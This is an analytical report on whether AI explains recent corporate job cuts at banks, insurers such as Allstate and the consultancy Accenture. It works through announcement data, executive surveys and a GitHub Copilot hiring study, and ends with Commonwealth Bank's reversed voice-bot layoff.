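| | Goldman's routine cuts | Goldman's OneGS 3.0 cuts | Standard Chartered's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | about 1,450 to 2,400 a year | no total, "limited" | about 7,800 |
| Share of all staff | 3% to 5% a year | not stated | 9.5%, or about 2% a year |
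| Deadline | repeats every year | end of 2025 | 2030 |
| Stated role of AI | none | expected productivity gains | replaces some support work |

Standard Chartered's plan would remove a smaller share of staff each year than Goldman routinely cuts. But Goldman normally hires new people after its performance cuts, while Standard Chartered intends to reduce its number of support roles permanently.

The Challenger report is a rough check on whether American banks are doing the same. Blumenfeld names nine industries that announced more job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year before, and says the other 21 announced fewer. The nine include financial technology and insurance but not ordinary banking. Unless Challenger counts many bank jobs as financial technology, US banks as a group announced fewer cuts than in the same period of 2025. AI could still be affecting bank jobs, since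 the count doesn't include attrition or foreign employers such as Standard Chartered.

Financial technology firms announced 15,034 cuts, up 254%. The payments company Block may account for much of that. Its 4,000 or more AI-related cuts would make up over a quarter of the total if Challenger's firm counted them in this industry.

### Allstate and the insurers' record month

The insurers' 5,711 cuts in November 2026 broke a record of 5,459 set in November 2008, during the financial crisis. By early October, insurance carriers and related businesses had already lost more jobs than they did between 2008 and 2011, according to *Insurance job losses now worse than the financial crisis* (Sellers, 2026).

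Andy Challenger named Allstate, a large US home and car insurer, as a company that had tied sizable cuts to AI, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Inland News Today quoted him as saying that the month's consumer-goods makers and insurers in general were linking AI and automation to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". The claim that Allstate attributed its cuts to AI therefore rests on Challenger's account of the company's reasons.

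The size of Allstate's plan can be estimated in the same way as Procter & Gamble's, because Blumenfeld gives November totals for both the industry and Illinois, where Allstate is based.

| Announced cuts | November 2025 | November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, all states | 649 | 5,711 | 5,062 |
| Illinois, all industries | 2,058 | 7,160 | 5,102 |

The two increases are almost identical, and an entry of about 5,000 jobs for Allstate would explain both. The plan can't have added more than 5,711. The match could be a coincidence, because other insurers and other Illinois employers announce cuts too. Missouri's total also jumped, from 105 to 10,362, and some of those jobs may have been in insurance.

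Procter & Gamble's plan probably added around 15,000 job cuts to November's total, and Allstate's around 5,000. If the estimate is right and Challenger's firm attributed all of these cuts to AI, the two companies would account for about 20,000 of the month's 20,992 AI-cited cuts. AI would then have appeared as a reason outside the technology industry, as Challenger said, but almost entirely at two very large employers.

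Allstate's chief executive, Tom Wilson, told investors in early November that the company's AI assistant, ALLIE, had "been expanded to handle millions of service calls" and would gain more capabilities in early 2027. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026) quotes him and predicts that investors will see the savings in Allstate's expenses. This is better evidence for task replacement than Goldman or Standard Chartered has offered, because ALLIE was in use before the cuts and does work that people used to do.

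If a call takes an employee ten minutes, including notes, a million calls take about 167,000 hours. If each employee spends 1,500 hours a year on calls, that is the working time of about 111 people, a small fraction of the 5,000 jobs.

| Calls that AI completes in a year | Employees' worth of work |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 111 |
| 5 million | 556 |
| 10 million | 1,111 |
| 45 million | 5,000 |

Wilson's "millions" would have to mean around 45 million a year to cover a cut of 5,000. ALLIE may also pass some calls to a person after a few questions, which saves less time. A cut of that size would therefore have to include other work, such as handling claims, or depend on what the system will do later. *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the company's next step is a personal AI agent for its customers. If customers use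 it to change a policy themselves, Allstate could avoid many calls, but it has not made that saving yet.

Allstate had other reasons to save money. The day before Hemenway's article, the same publication reported that higher catastrophe losses had reduced the company's third-quarter net income by 45%. Such losses vary so much from year to year that they are a poor explanation for a permanent cut, though a bad quarter can make one easier to announce.

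In 2020, before generative AI was widely available, Allstate announced a restructuring that affected about 3,800 employees, many of them in claims. It wanted to lower its costs so that it could price car insurance competitively and keep its margins. An insurer with that goal has reason to cut staff whenever it can, so AI may have made the 2026 cuts possible without being the original reason for them.

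The trade press has been similarly cautious about the insurance industry's job losses. *Insurance keeps losing jobs. AI is only part of the story* (Sellers, 2026) attributes the losses in official employment data only partly to AI. *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?* (Snape, 2026) found it unclear whether the payroll savings that insurers had moved into technology were producing the expected results. Snape's description fits a shift in budgets from payroll to technology, and suggests that some insurers cut staff before they knew whether the technology would be worth the investment.

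### More vacancies, but hardly more hiring

Job openings in finance and insurance more than doubled in a year, the steepest rise of any industry, even as insurers announced record cuts. Sellers (2026), in *Insurance job openings surge to 443,000 even as insurers keep cutting staff*, reports that hiring barely moved and that insurance payrolls fell again in October. Although the headline refers only to insurance, the 443,000 openings very likely include jobs at banks, because his summary refers to finance and insurance together.

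An opening shows only that a company is looking for someone, so the extra openings don't by themselves disprove the idea that AI is removing the need for staff, although employers don't normally advertise jobs that they expect software to do. There were more than twice as many openings but almost no extra hiring, so vacancies were taking more than twice as long to fill. For example, if an industry fills 100 jobs a month and has 100 vacancies at any time, each job stays open for about a month. With 200 vacancies and the same 100 hires, each stays open for about two months.

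Firms may be looking for skills that few applicants have, perhaps including building and supervising AI systems. That would fit an industry that cuts clerks while searching for engineers. Firms may also be advertising without much urgency, or waiting to see whether they still need the post in six months. If they badly want scarce specialists, they should be raising their pay offers, but they have no reason to if they are in no hurry.

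Insurers' plans were more optimistic than November's announcements suggest. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Industry Labor Market Study Shows Slowing Turnover and Modest Growth* (2026) covers a survey in which 49% of US insurers planned to increase their staff over the next twelve months and 78% expected modest revenue growth. Because the survey counts companies rather than jobs, its results could look positive even if total employment fell. If twenty small insurers each add ten people and Allstate cuts 5,000, nearly all the companies are growing, but the industry has lost 4,800 jobs.

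The same study found that turnover was slowing, which makes it harder to cut staff without layoffs. An insurer that loses 10% of its staff in a normal year can reduce headcount by 5% if it replaces half of them. If only 6% leave, it has to keep five out of six vacated posts empty for the same cut, including many that it needs filled, and layoffs start to look easier.

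## Consulting: Accenture and staff who could not be retrained

Accenture, a consulting and IT-services company based in Dublin, shrank by over 11,000 employees during the summer of 2025, then added 35,000 over the next year. While Goldman Sachs and Standard Chartered spoke of needing fewer people, Accenture said it needed people with different skills and was letting go of some employees it couldn't retrain.

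### What the $865 million paid for

In September 2025, presenting Accenture's results for the year to 31 August, chief executive Julie Sweet said the company was "exiting on a compressed timeline" people for whom retraining was "not a viable path for the skills we need", according to Accenture's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2025 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2025). She called retraining the company's primary strategy and expected total headcount to grow over the following year, including in the United States and Europe.

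The exits were part of a six-month programme that Accenture expected to cost about $865 million. That total covered severance pay and losses on two businesses that Accenture had bought earlier and now wanted to sell. If Accenture valued a business at $200 million in its accounts but could get only $120 million for it, it would record an $80 million loss without dismissing anybody. The finance chief, Angie Park, didn't say on the call how much of the $865 million was severance.

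The programme ended in November 2025 and cost $923 million, according to Accenture's *First Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2025). The last three months cost $308 million instead of the expected $250 million, mostly because of severance.

The number of people who left is harder to establish. People Matters reports that Accenture confirmed 11,419 job cuts in the quarter to August 2025. That figure appears to be the net fall in headcount, from about 791,000 to 779,000, not a count of dismissals. Headcount would have fallen by the same amount if 20,000 people had joined that quarter and 31,419 had left for any reason. Layoff trackers that list 11,000 Accenture job cuts also seem to have treated the net fall as layoffs.

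The cost of the programme suggests that 11,419 is too low, or that the people who left were well paid. For 11,419 people, the $923 million cost comes to about $80,800 each, and the savings of over $1 billion that Park expected come to at least $87,600 each. Accenture's revenue in 2025 was only about $89,500 per employee, so its average salary must have been well below that. The two unwanted businesses account for part of both sums, but they would have to account for a large share to bring the figures down to an ordinary employee's pay.

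### How Accenture sorted its staff

Accenture described four things that could happen to its workforce, in varying detail.

| Route | What Accenture disclosed |
|---|---|
| Training | More than 550,000 people trained in the basics of generative AI by September 2025 |
| Moving to other work | A plan to "rotate" the workforce toward new skills, with no count of people who changed roles |
| Leaving | Exits where retraining was not viable, with no count and no criteria |
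| Hiring | Growth in all three of its regions, with no total for new recruits |

Accenture staff completed about 8 million hours of training between September and November 2025, an average of roughly ten hours each. That is enough to learn to use an AI assistant, but not to retrain a manual software tester as a data engineer.

Sweet's phrase "not a viable path" is also narrower than the common summary that these people could not be retrained. Suppose the tester could become a good data engineer after a year of study on a $60,000 salary. If dismissing the tester costs $30,000 and recruiting an experienced engineer costs $15,000, Accenture saves $15,000 and gets the engineer a year sooner, assuming both engineers earn the same. Retraining the tester might therefore be possible but not worthwhile for the company, especially if it has given itself six months.

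When Jamie Friedman, an analyst at the financial firm Susquehanna, asked how AI compared with earlier changes in technology, Sweet replied that demand for new skills was arriving faster, which was "why we're being very decisive".

She did not claim AI was already doing the work of those who left. Accenture's stock-market filing mentions AI only in a separate part of the plan, as one way to run the company more efficiently. Fortune (2025) called the whole programme an "AI-related reorg", which is fair if it means AI changed which skills Accenture wanted.

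Accenture was recruiting while it cut staff, which is consistent with people leaving because they lacked the skills it needed. But given the high cost per head, it may also have been removing expensive staff. A breakdown of the leavers by age, grade and country would help show whether it was.

### Turnover, not shrinkage

By the end of August 2026, Accenture had about 814,000 employees. The June 2026 figure below comes from Accenture's *Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026).

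| Date | Headcount | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 791,000 | |
| August 2025 | 779,000 | −12,000 |
| December 2025 | 784,000 | +5,000 |
| June 2026 | 798,000 | +14,000 |
| August 2026 | 814,000 | +16,000 |

Accenture's headcount grew by 35,000, or 4.5%, in the year after the announcement. Measured from May 2025, before the exits, it grew by 23,000, or 2.9%. Either way, the company more than replaced the people it lost, so the exits were turnover.

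Some of the growth came from buying other companies. Accenture expected acquisitions to add about 1.5 percentage points to its revenue growth in the 2026 financial year. If they increased headcount by the same percentage, they brought in about 12,000 people, and ordinary recruitment added a net 23,000.

The number of AI and data specialists at Accenture rose much faster, from 40,000 in its 2023 financial year to 77,000 in September 2025 and nearly 80,000 that December. They were still only a tenth of the workforce. Between September and December their number rose by almost 3,000 while total headcount rose by 5,000, so the number of other staff also grew slightly.

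An existing employee who retrains as a data engineer adds to Accenture's count of specialists but not to its headcount, so the increase of 37,000 specialists between 2023 and 2025 shouldn't be read as 37,000 new jobs. Accenture didn't say how many of the specialists it retrained, hired or gained through acquisitions, although that split would be the best evidence of how well retraining worked.

Employees who stayed had better prospects of promotion. Accenture promoted about 124,000 people in the 2026 financial year, 30% more than the year before.

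### When faster work earns less

Consultancies have traditionally sold their employees' time. In an *hourly contract*, the client pays for each hour worked, so a tool that shortens the job also reduces the bill. In a *fixed-price contract*, the client pays an agreed price for the result, and the consultancy keeps whatever it saves until the client negotiates a new price.

Suppose a software upgrade takes a consultancy 1,000 hours. The firm charges $100 an hour and pays its staff $70. An AI tool that costs $3,000 to use cuts the work to 700 hours.

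| Contract | Hours | Client pays | Consultancy's cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind, before AI | 1,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Hourly, with AI | 700 | $70,000 | $52,000 | $18,000 |
| Fixed-price, with AI | 700 | $100,000 | $52,000 | $48,000 |
| Fixed-price, after the client negotiates | 700 | $75,000 | $52,000 | $23,000 |

Under the hourly contract, the tool makes the consultancy more productive but cuts its profit by 40%. Under the fixed-price contract, the tool brings a windfall, but probably a temporary one, because rivals have the tool too and the client will eventually ask for a discount. The job needs 30% less labour in all three cases with AI.

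Tien-Tsin Huang, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked Sweet in September 2025 whether AI might be "deflationary" for Accenture. She said it was not, because clients spend what they save on the next project in a nearly unlimited list of technology work.

In the example, her argument holds better for revenue than for jobs. If the client spends the whole $25,000 discount on more work from the same consultancy, it buys a third of another project and revenue returns to $100,000. But the combined work takes about 933 hours, so the consultancy still needs 7% less labour. If the client spends half the discount elsewhere, revenue falls as well.

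Sweet cited Ecolab, a client that sells water and hygiene services, as an example of what the technology can do. Ecolab had matched customers' payments to invoices entirely by hand, and AI agents built with Accenture now automate about 60% of that work. Accenture runs many such office processes for its clients under *managed services* contracts, which bring in about half its revenue. If Accenture's own employees had been matching the invoices, the agents would have reduced Accenture's work instead of Ecolab's.

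AI has also brought Accenture new business. Its revenue from generative AI and related work tripled to $2.7 billion in the 2025 financial year. The increase of about $1.8 billion was over a third of the company's total growth that year, though some clients presumably bought AI projects instead of other work from Accenture. The company stopped publishing the figure after December 2025, saying AI had become part of nearly everything it did. Outsiders can therefore no longer compare the revenue AI brings in with the revenue it takes away.

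Accenture has been moving away from charging by the hour. About 60% of its work was at a fixed price in the 2025 financial year, ten percentage points more than three years earlier. AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings* puts the share at over 65% of new contracts a year later. In 2026 Accenture also agreed to buy Dragos, which makes security software for power grids and factories, partly because Dragos's income doesn't depend on how many people it assigns to a client. Sweet said that clients who have bought a service by the hour for years are slow to change how they pay, so it is easier to start with new products.

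So far Accenture seems to be neither losing heavily from AI nor keeping large gains from it. Its adjusted operating margin rose from 15.6% to 15.8% in the 2026 financial year. AlphaSense also reports lower prices in many parts of the business in the final quarter, as the last row of the example would suggest, although ordinary competition lowers prices too.

### Weak demand and lost government contracts

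Accenture had another reason to cut staff in the summer of 2025, as US government agencies were delaying and cancelling consulting contracts under the federal cost-cutting drive. Reuters' *Accenture beats revenue estimates, plans $865 million restructuring amid AI shift* (2025) put federal work at 8% of Accenture's 2024 revenue and the reduction in its annual growth at about 0.2 percentage points.

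The losses came more suddenly than the annual figure suggests. In the quarter to August 2025, when headcount fell, the federal business reduced growth by 1.5 percentage points. A proportional cut to Accenture's workforce would have been about 11,900 people, close to the actual fall of 11,419.

That match is probably misleading. Accenture's revenue per employee is an average over its global workforce, and consultants in Washington almost certainly bill far more than that. The lost contracts would therefore have supported fewer than 11,900 jobs.

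Still, both explanations can apply to the same person. A consultant who has spent ten years on one agency's benefits system has valuable skills until the agency cancels the contract. Accenture could then truthfully say that the consultant lacked the skills it needed, even though a budget decision, not AI, had made the consultant redundant.

Weak demand across the rest of the company is a less convincing cause. Accenture's revenue rose 7% in the 2025 financial year, and without the federal business it would have risen 6% in the last quarter. Its consultants' *utilization*, the share of their available time spent on paid client work, had reached 93%, which a Goldman Sachs analyst described as a record.

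Dismissing idle staff raises utilization too, so the record doesn't settle the question. If 92 of 100 consultants are on client work and the firm dismisses one of the other eight, utilization rises from 92% to 93% without any new business. Sweet said the exits were not really related to the rise.

Accenture kept adding people the following year, even though demand weakened. In the quarter to May 2026, new contracts fell 2% in dollars, and the conflict in the Middle East cost about $100 million in expected revenue. Jain and Khandelwal (2026), in *Accenture postQ*, singled out managed services as especially weak, and Accenture said that a couple of large deals there had slipped into the next financial year. Yet its headcount rose by 14,000 between December and June. The company evidently doesn't cut staff whenever orders dip, so something more specific than weak demand, such as the federal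 losses or the change in skills, must explain the exits of 2025.

### Slower hiring in 2027

Slower hiring may eventually be better evidence of AI's effect on Accenture than the exits were. In October 2026, Sweet said AI had helped raise revenue per employee and would let the company take on more work without hiring at the same rate (Fairfield, 2026, *Accenture CEO*).

Accenture's revenue per employee rose modestly in the quarter to August 2026, by a little over 2% from a year earlier. Revenue grew 7% at constant exchange rates, while headcount grew 4.5%. The same calculation for the previous quarter gives about 2%. Accenture's prices were stable or falling, so higher prices don't explain the increase. Sweet's claim that AI contributed is therefore plausible, although selling more software would have the same effect.

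Business Standard's *Accenture bets on AI, targets mid-single-digit growth for next two years* (2026) reports that Accenture does not expect faster growth until its 2029 financial year. For 2027 it forecasts revenue growth of 3% to 6%, with at least two percentage points coming from acquisitions and the remaining 1% to 4% from the existing business. If revenue per employee rises another 2%, the existing business would need about 8,000 fewer people at the low end and about 16,000 more at the high end.

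Fairfield writes that Accenture plans to "add workers" in every market in 2027, at a slower rate. AlphaSense writes that it will *hire* in every market, but less than in 2026. The difference matters because much of the hiring, as at Walmart, only replaces people who leave, so Accenture could hire in every market and still end up with fewer employees.

According to both accounts, the recruits will include entry-level staff. Accenture says it is changing the work they do, but it hasn't said how many it will hire.

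## Whether AI was the real reason for the cuts

A company's stated reason for a job cut can be misleading. Managers may blame AI for a cut they would have made anyway, which is called AI-washing, or leave AI out of the explanation when it played a part. They have incentives to do both, and announcements alone can't show how often either happens. Surveys of executives and studies of what firms do after adopting AI are better evidence, although they can't establish why a particular company cut particular jobs.

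### Reasons to blame AI

When companies attribute job cuts to AI, their most obvious audience is investors. Fortune reported in January 2026 that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics had argued that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or excessive hiring. Oxford Economics only suspected that firms were doing this, so its report is better evidence of an incentive than of actual behaviour. Wharton professor Peter Cappelli made the same point to CFO Brew in November, calling AI layoffs "the kind of thing investors want to hear".

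Investors sometimes respond well to layoffs. Shares in Cisco, which makes networking equipment, jumped 13% after it announced 4,000 layoffs in May 2026, according to *CEOs blame AI for layoffs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But one company's share price can rise for many reasons. *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. The average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, and more than half of the announcements drew a negative or negligible reaction.

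A share-price reaction of zero doesn't remove a company's incentive to blame AI for job cuts. If its shares would have fallen 5% after it admitted to weak sales, zero is a good outcome. Testing this would require comparing similar cuts that companies explained differently, but Ma's average combines companies with good and bad underlying news.

Companies can also cite AI alongside a less flattering cause. When Wix, an Israeli maker of website-building software, cut about 20% of its staff in May 2026, its chief executive cited both the strong shekel and the need to adapt to AI. Nobody outside Wix can tell how many of the roughly 1,000 jobs it would have kept if the shekel had been weaker. Tom's Hardware mentions tariffs and trade uncertainty as another possible cause of cuts that companies blamed on AI. The evidence for this is thinner, and some employers do cite tariffs openly, since the Challenger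 report has a separate heading for them.

Overhiring is the most plausible hidden cause of Amazon's cuts, but Amazon is an awkward example of AI-washing, or falsely blaming AI for layoffs, because it mostly gave other reasons, as did UPS and Walmart. Much of the link to AI came from other people. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, observes that Amazon's layoffs raised fears about AI even though the company attributed them to bureaucracy.

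*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon's 16,000 cuts of January 2026 among layoffs for which nearly all the companies gave AI as the main reason, but Amazon's memo announcing those cuts didn't mention AI.

### Reasons to leave AI out

An employer that blames AI for layoffs may find the remaining staff less willing to use it. Ma and colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI became sharply more negative after a company announced AI layoffs. Comments about job security were the most negative. Firms whose staff felt better about AI also tended to be more productive, but a struggling firm could easily have both unhappy staff and low productivity for other reasons.

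Recruitment is another concern. Andy Challenger told Axios (*CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs*, 2026) that a reputation for trying to replace employees with software could "taint a company". The article advises executives not to present layoffs as an AI success, because a message that pleases investors can seem callous to everyone else.

Unions and politicians give companies further reasons for caution. UPS has to negotiate with the Teamsters, so it gains little by advertising software as a substitute for drivers. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll that Rogelberg cites, 71% of Americans feared permanent job losses from AI. New York's WARN form includes a question about automation, so an employer's answer could become a political statistic. Standard Chartered's chief executive faced a backlash for speaking bluntly.

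Direct evidence that companies hide AI's role is scarce. The closest case among the five is UPS, which told investors in 2024 that AI was part of the reason for its cuts and then played it down. Amazon's silence about AI in January 2026 is equally consistent with concealment and an ordinary reorganisation.

### What executives report in surveys

Executives have less reason to impress investors or calm staff when they answer a survey, because researchers usually publish only the combined answers. But executives can still misjudge what AI has done.

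In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 60% of executives reported cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% reported large cuts tied to AI already in use. HCAMag quotes the researchers' conclusion that anticipatory cuts were "thirty times the number made from actual AI implementation".

That ratio is too high because it compares anticipatory reductions of every size with only the large reductions from working systems. Large anticipatory reductions, which 21% of executives reported, were about ten times as common as large reductions from working systems. The survey also counted executives, so it can't show how many jobs each kind of cut eliminated. If one company cuts 50 jobs because of a working chatbot and ten others each cut five because they expect to have one, anticipatory cuts are ten times as common but eliminate the same number of jobs.

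Even at a ratio of ten to one, executives were still acting on forecasts more often than on results. Another 29% said they were hiring fewer people than normal, according to Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has surveyed businesses in and around New York City about AI every year since 2024. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports the August 2026 results. Among service firms that used AI, 4% had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier. Since 61% of service firms used AI, the 4% represents about 2.4% of all service firms. No manufacturers reported layoffs because of AI in either year.

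AI affected hiring more than layoffs, but in both directions. About 15% of the service firms using AI had hired fewer people because of it, and about 13% had hired more. Just over a third had retrained staff. Accenture's decision to dismiss people it judged unsuited to retraining was therefore an unusual response to AI, at least compared with firms in this region.

The New York surveys also show that firms' forecasts of AI layoffs can be unreliable. In 2025, 13% of service firms using AI expected it to influence layoffs over the next six months, according to Quartz's *Fed finds AI isn’t rapidly replacing jobs yet*. About the same share had expected this in 2024, but only 1% later reported such layoffs. The comparison is inexact because each August survey asks only about the preceding six months, missing layoffs between about September and January. Still, a gap that wide suggests many firms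 expected cuts they didn't make.

Ten percent of executives in Texas and neighbouring areas told the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that AI had reduced their need for workers, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025). A company can need fewer workers without laying anyone off, so this figure is compatible with the lower one from New York.

In a national survey conducted around the end of 2025, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*) asked 734 finance executives how much AI had changed their firms' total employment that year and how much they expected it to do so in 2026. On average, they reported almost no change for 2025. For 2026, firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce employment by an average of 0.7%, while smaller firms expected a slight increase.

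After weighting the answers to match the US economy, the researchers estimated a loss of about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or just under 0.4% of the workforce. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 262,000 to 741,000. Finance and high-skill services account for about three-quarters of the estimated loss, so the estimate fits Goldman Sachs's plans better than those of UPS or Walmart. John Graham, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that this was "not the doomsday job scenario" of some headlines.

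| Survey | Effect of AI so far | Expected effect or cuts in anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| Davenport and Srinivasan, 1,006 executives | 2% made large reductions | 60% made reductions, including 21% large ones |
| New York Fed, 2025, service firms using AI | 1% laid off staff in six months | 13% expected AI to influence layoffs within six months |
| New York Fed, 2026, service firms using AI | 4% laid off staff in six months | not reported |
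| Baslandze and colleagues, 734 finance executives | almost no change in employment in 2025 | just under 0.4% fewer jobs in 2026 |

60% of executives can report cuts even though the economy is expected to lose so few jobs, because many firms can each make a small cut. In the finance survey, 44% of companies named some roles or responsibilities that AI would replace, but a company with 10,000 employees could truthfully give that answer and remove only 40 jobs. The New York survey also includes many small firms, which are less likely to have a department large enough to reduce.

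About 80% of companies in a survey by the research firm Gartner reported workforce reductions, but the survey found no correlation between those reductions and higher returns, according to Angelo (2026). It covered 350 executives at companies with yearly revenue of at least $1 billion. If working AI systems had made most of the departing staff unnecessary, the companies that cut jobs should have had an advantage. A delay between the cuts and the savings could hide that advantage, so the result casts doubt on the claim that AI replaced these workers but doesn't rule it out.

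### What firms do after they adopt AI

Surveys depend on executives knowing what AI caused. Researchers can instead track hiring and departures after a firm starts using AI, but simple comparisons between firms can be badly wrong. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) found that early adopters of an AI coding assistant had already been hiring more people before it existed, so comparing them with other firms would make AI appear to create jobs.

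Comparing an adopter's hiring before and after adoption would overstate the AI assistant's effect, because hiring also fell at firms that never adopted it during the study, from 2.7% of staff per month in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. A manager who bought an AI tool in 2023 and then saw hiring shrink could sincerely attribute the slump to the tool even if the tool didn't cause it.

Raymond and Dillon avoided both problems by using the dates of contract reviews. They studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers programmers' questions, at 5,414 multinational firms that employed 38% of US programmers. All the firms already stored their code on GitHub and reviewed their GitHub contracts on a regular schedule. Buying Copilot was easier during a review, when the firm's lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers were already meeting. GitHub and its customers had set these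 schedules before Copilot's launch in January 2023, so the dates affected when a firm adopted Copilot but had no obvious connection with how many programmers the firm wanted.

A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. They also hired fewer technical staff. The average firm hired about 55 a quarter before Copilot, and this fell to about 51 across all the reviewed firms. But the review didn't change most firms' decisions about Copilot, so the whole drop must come from the firms whose decisions it did change. The researchers estimate that hiring at those firms fell by 29%, to about 39 a quarter.

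At the firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers held steady. The number of people leaving didn't change. The review dates had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch or on the hiring of accountants after it, so a general budget squeeze is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

This study is the best evidence available that AI itself reduces a firm's demand for certain workers, but it is much stronger evidence of slower hiring than of layoffs. The effect is also small enough that outsiders would have trouble seeing it. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter is about 0.2% of the average firm's 8,000 employees. At that quarterly rate, Goldman Sachs, with 47,500 staff, would hire about 380 fewer people a year, which would be hard to notice among the bank's routine departures. Amazon's two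 large rounds, by contrast, removed 8.6% of its estimated corporate workforce in three months, and nothing in the study suggests that a coding assistant causes cuts that large.

The data end in June 2025, before the business versions of two more capable rivals, Claude Code and Cursor, came out. Newer tools that finish whole programming tasks could have larger effects, including on experienced staff. The study also covers only technical work, so it provides little evidence about Allstate's call centres or UPS's sorting hubs. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

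Yu and colleagues studied a wider range of businesses with a weaker method. They had a language model score large US companies' AI adoption from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business), based on the passages about AI in their annual reports. After adjusting for lasting differences between companies and for the year, companies outside the technology sector that scored 2 to 4 had about 2% to 6% fewer employees than those that scored 1, while those that scored 5 had about 20% more.

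That pattern doesn't suggest that staff numbers fall steadily as AI use rises, but it can't show what AI caused. Larger companies may be better able to afford AI, as the researchers suggest, and few companies outside technology scored 5.

The scores also reflect a company's business more than its layoffs. Amazon and Accenture scored 5 in 2025, while UPS, Walmart and Goldman scored 3. Amazon and Accenture both sell AI services, so their annual reports would discuss AI at length even if it had replaced none of their own staff. UPS scored 1 in every year through 2024, although Tomé had by then described how it used machine learning in pricing. A company can therefore score low even if it uses AI, including in the ways most likely to affect a few office jobs.

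### Osterman's objection and Challenger's reply

Paul Osterman, a professor emeritus at the MIT Sloan School of Management, told Quiroz-Gutierrez in May 2026 that companies were mostly using AI as a cover for layoffs. Executives now promise that AI will make teams smaller, flatter and more productive, but "they've been saying that for 20 years", he said. Recessions have also given companies cover to dismiss people they already wanted to lose. AI has the added advantage of letting companies attribute layoffs to the technology instead of to management.

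Osterman's history is a good reason to distrust phrases like "leaner" and "fewer layers", which both Amazon and Walmart used, but it doesn't show that AI is irrelevant this time. A manager who has wanted a smaller team for 20 years may now be able to run one because software has taken over some of the work. Osterman accepts that AI puts some pressure on companies to restructure.

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, is also sceptical of claims that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. She told Human Resources Director that workplace AI projects fail when companies start by asking what they can automate instead of which business problem they need to solve. The article adds that a plan looks much like plain cost-cutting if it doesn't specify the work being redesigned. By that standard, Goldman's programme is more credible than Amazon's cuts, because Goldman listed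 six areas of work, while Amazon's layoff memos didn't link any AI system to a particular team. Goldman's list still doesn't show that AI later did the work.

Andy Challenger partly agrees with the sceptics. In his firm's March 2026 report, quoted in Quartz (2026), he said AI was actually replacing roles in technology companies, where it can write code. He said other industries were still "testing the limits" of the technology, which was "costing jobs" even though it couldn't replace them completely. He told IT Brew (2026) that some tech companies were moving towards AI by cutting staff in activities they now considered less important.

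His main reply, which CBS News also quotes, is that the money for those roles is going to AI even when AI isn't taking over the work. The difference hardly matters to someone who has lost a job, but it matters a great deal for predicting the next cut, because a company that cuts jobs to pay for AI can dismiss anyone, including people whose work no AI can do. Those cuts could also stop once the company has built what it wanted, whereas improving software could keep replacing tasks for years.

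Ma found some support for Challenger's reply, since some companies laid people off before they invested in AI, to free up the money. But most firms spend too little on AI for this to explain many cuts. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median firm with at least 500 employees expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, which would pay for three jobs if each costs $100,000 a year. About 30% of these larger firms planned to spend over $1 million, but an employer with thousands of staff could fund even that without a layoff.

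Challenger's argument works best for the few companies with enormous capital spending, and Amazon is the only one of the five that clearly qualifies. Even at Amazon, the estimated savings from the job cuts cover only 8% of one year's increase in capital spending.

In February 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that some companies blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway and that AI was also displacing some workers, Fortune reported. He said he didn't know the proportions. The surveys and the Copilot study suggest that displacement by AI outside technology was small up to 2025 and happened mainly through reduced hiring.

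### Commonwealth Bank's reversal

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls reaching staff. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

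In August the bank reversed the decision, apologised and admitted it hadn't properly assessed whether it still needed the roles. It let the affected employees keep their jobs, move to other work or leave. The bank changed its mind before replacing the whole team, so this was more a cancelled cut than a rehiring.

The reversal is strong evidence that the bank's staffing forecast was wrong. It doesn't establish AI-washing, because the bank had a real system in use and may have believed that calls would keep falling. It also doesn't show that the bot was useless. If a bot handles 2,000 calls a week but customers make 3,000 more, the bot saves work but the bank still needs extra staff.

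Such cases can't show how often companies make this mistake. At Commonwealth Bank, a union could challenge the bank's figures and a tribunal could hear the complaint. An employer without either could refill the posts a year later, perhaps under new job titles or through an overseas contractor, without anyone outside noticing. So a lack of publicised rehiring doesn't prove that AI successfully took over the work.

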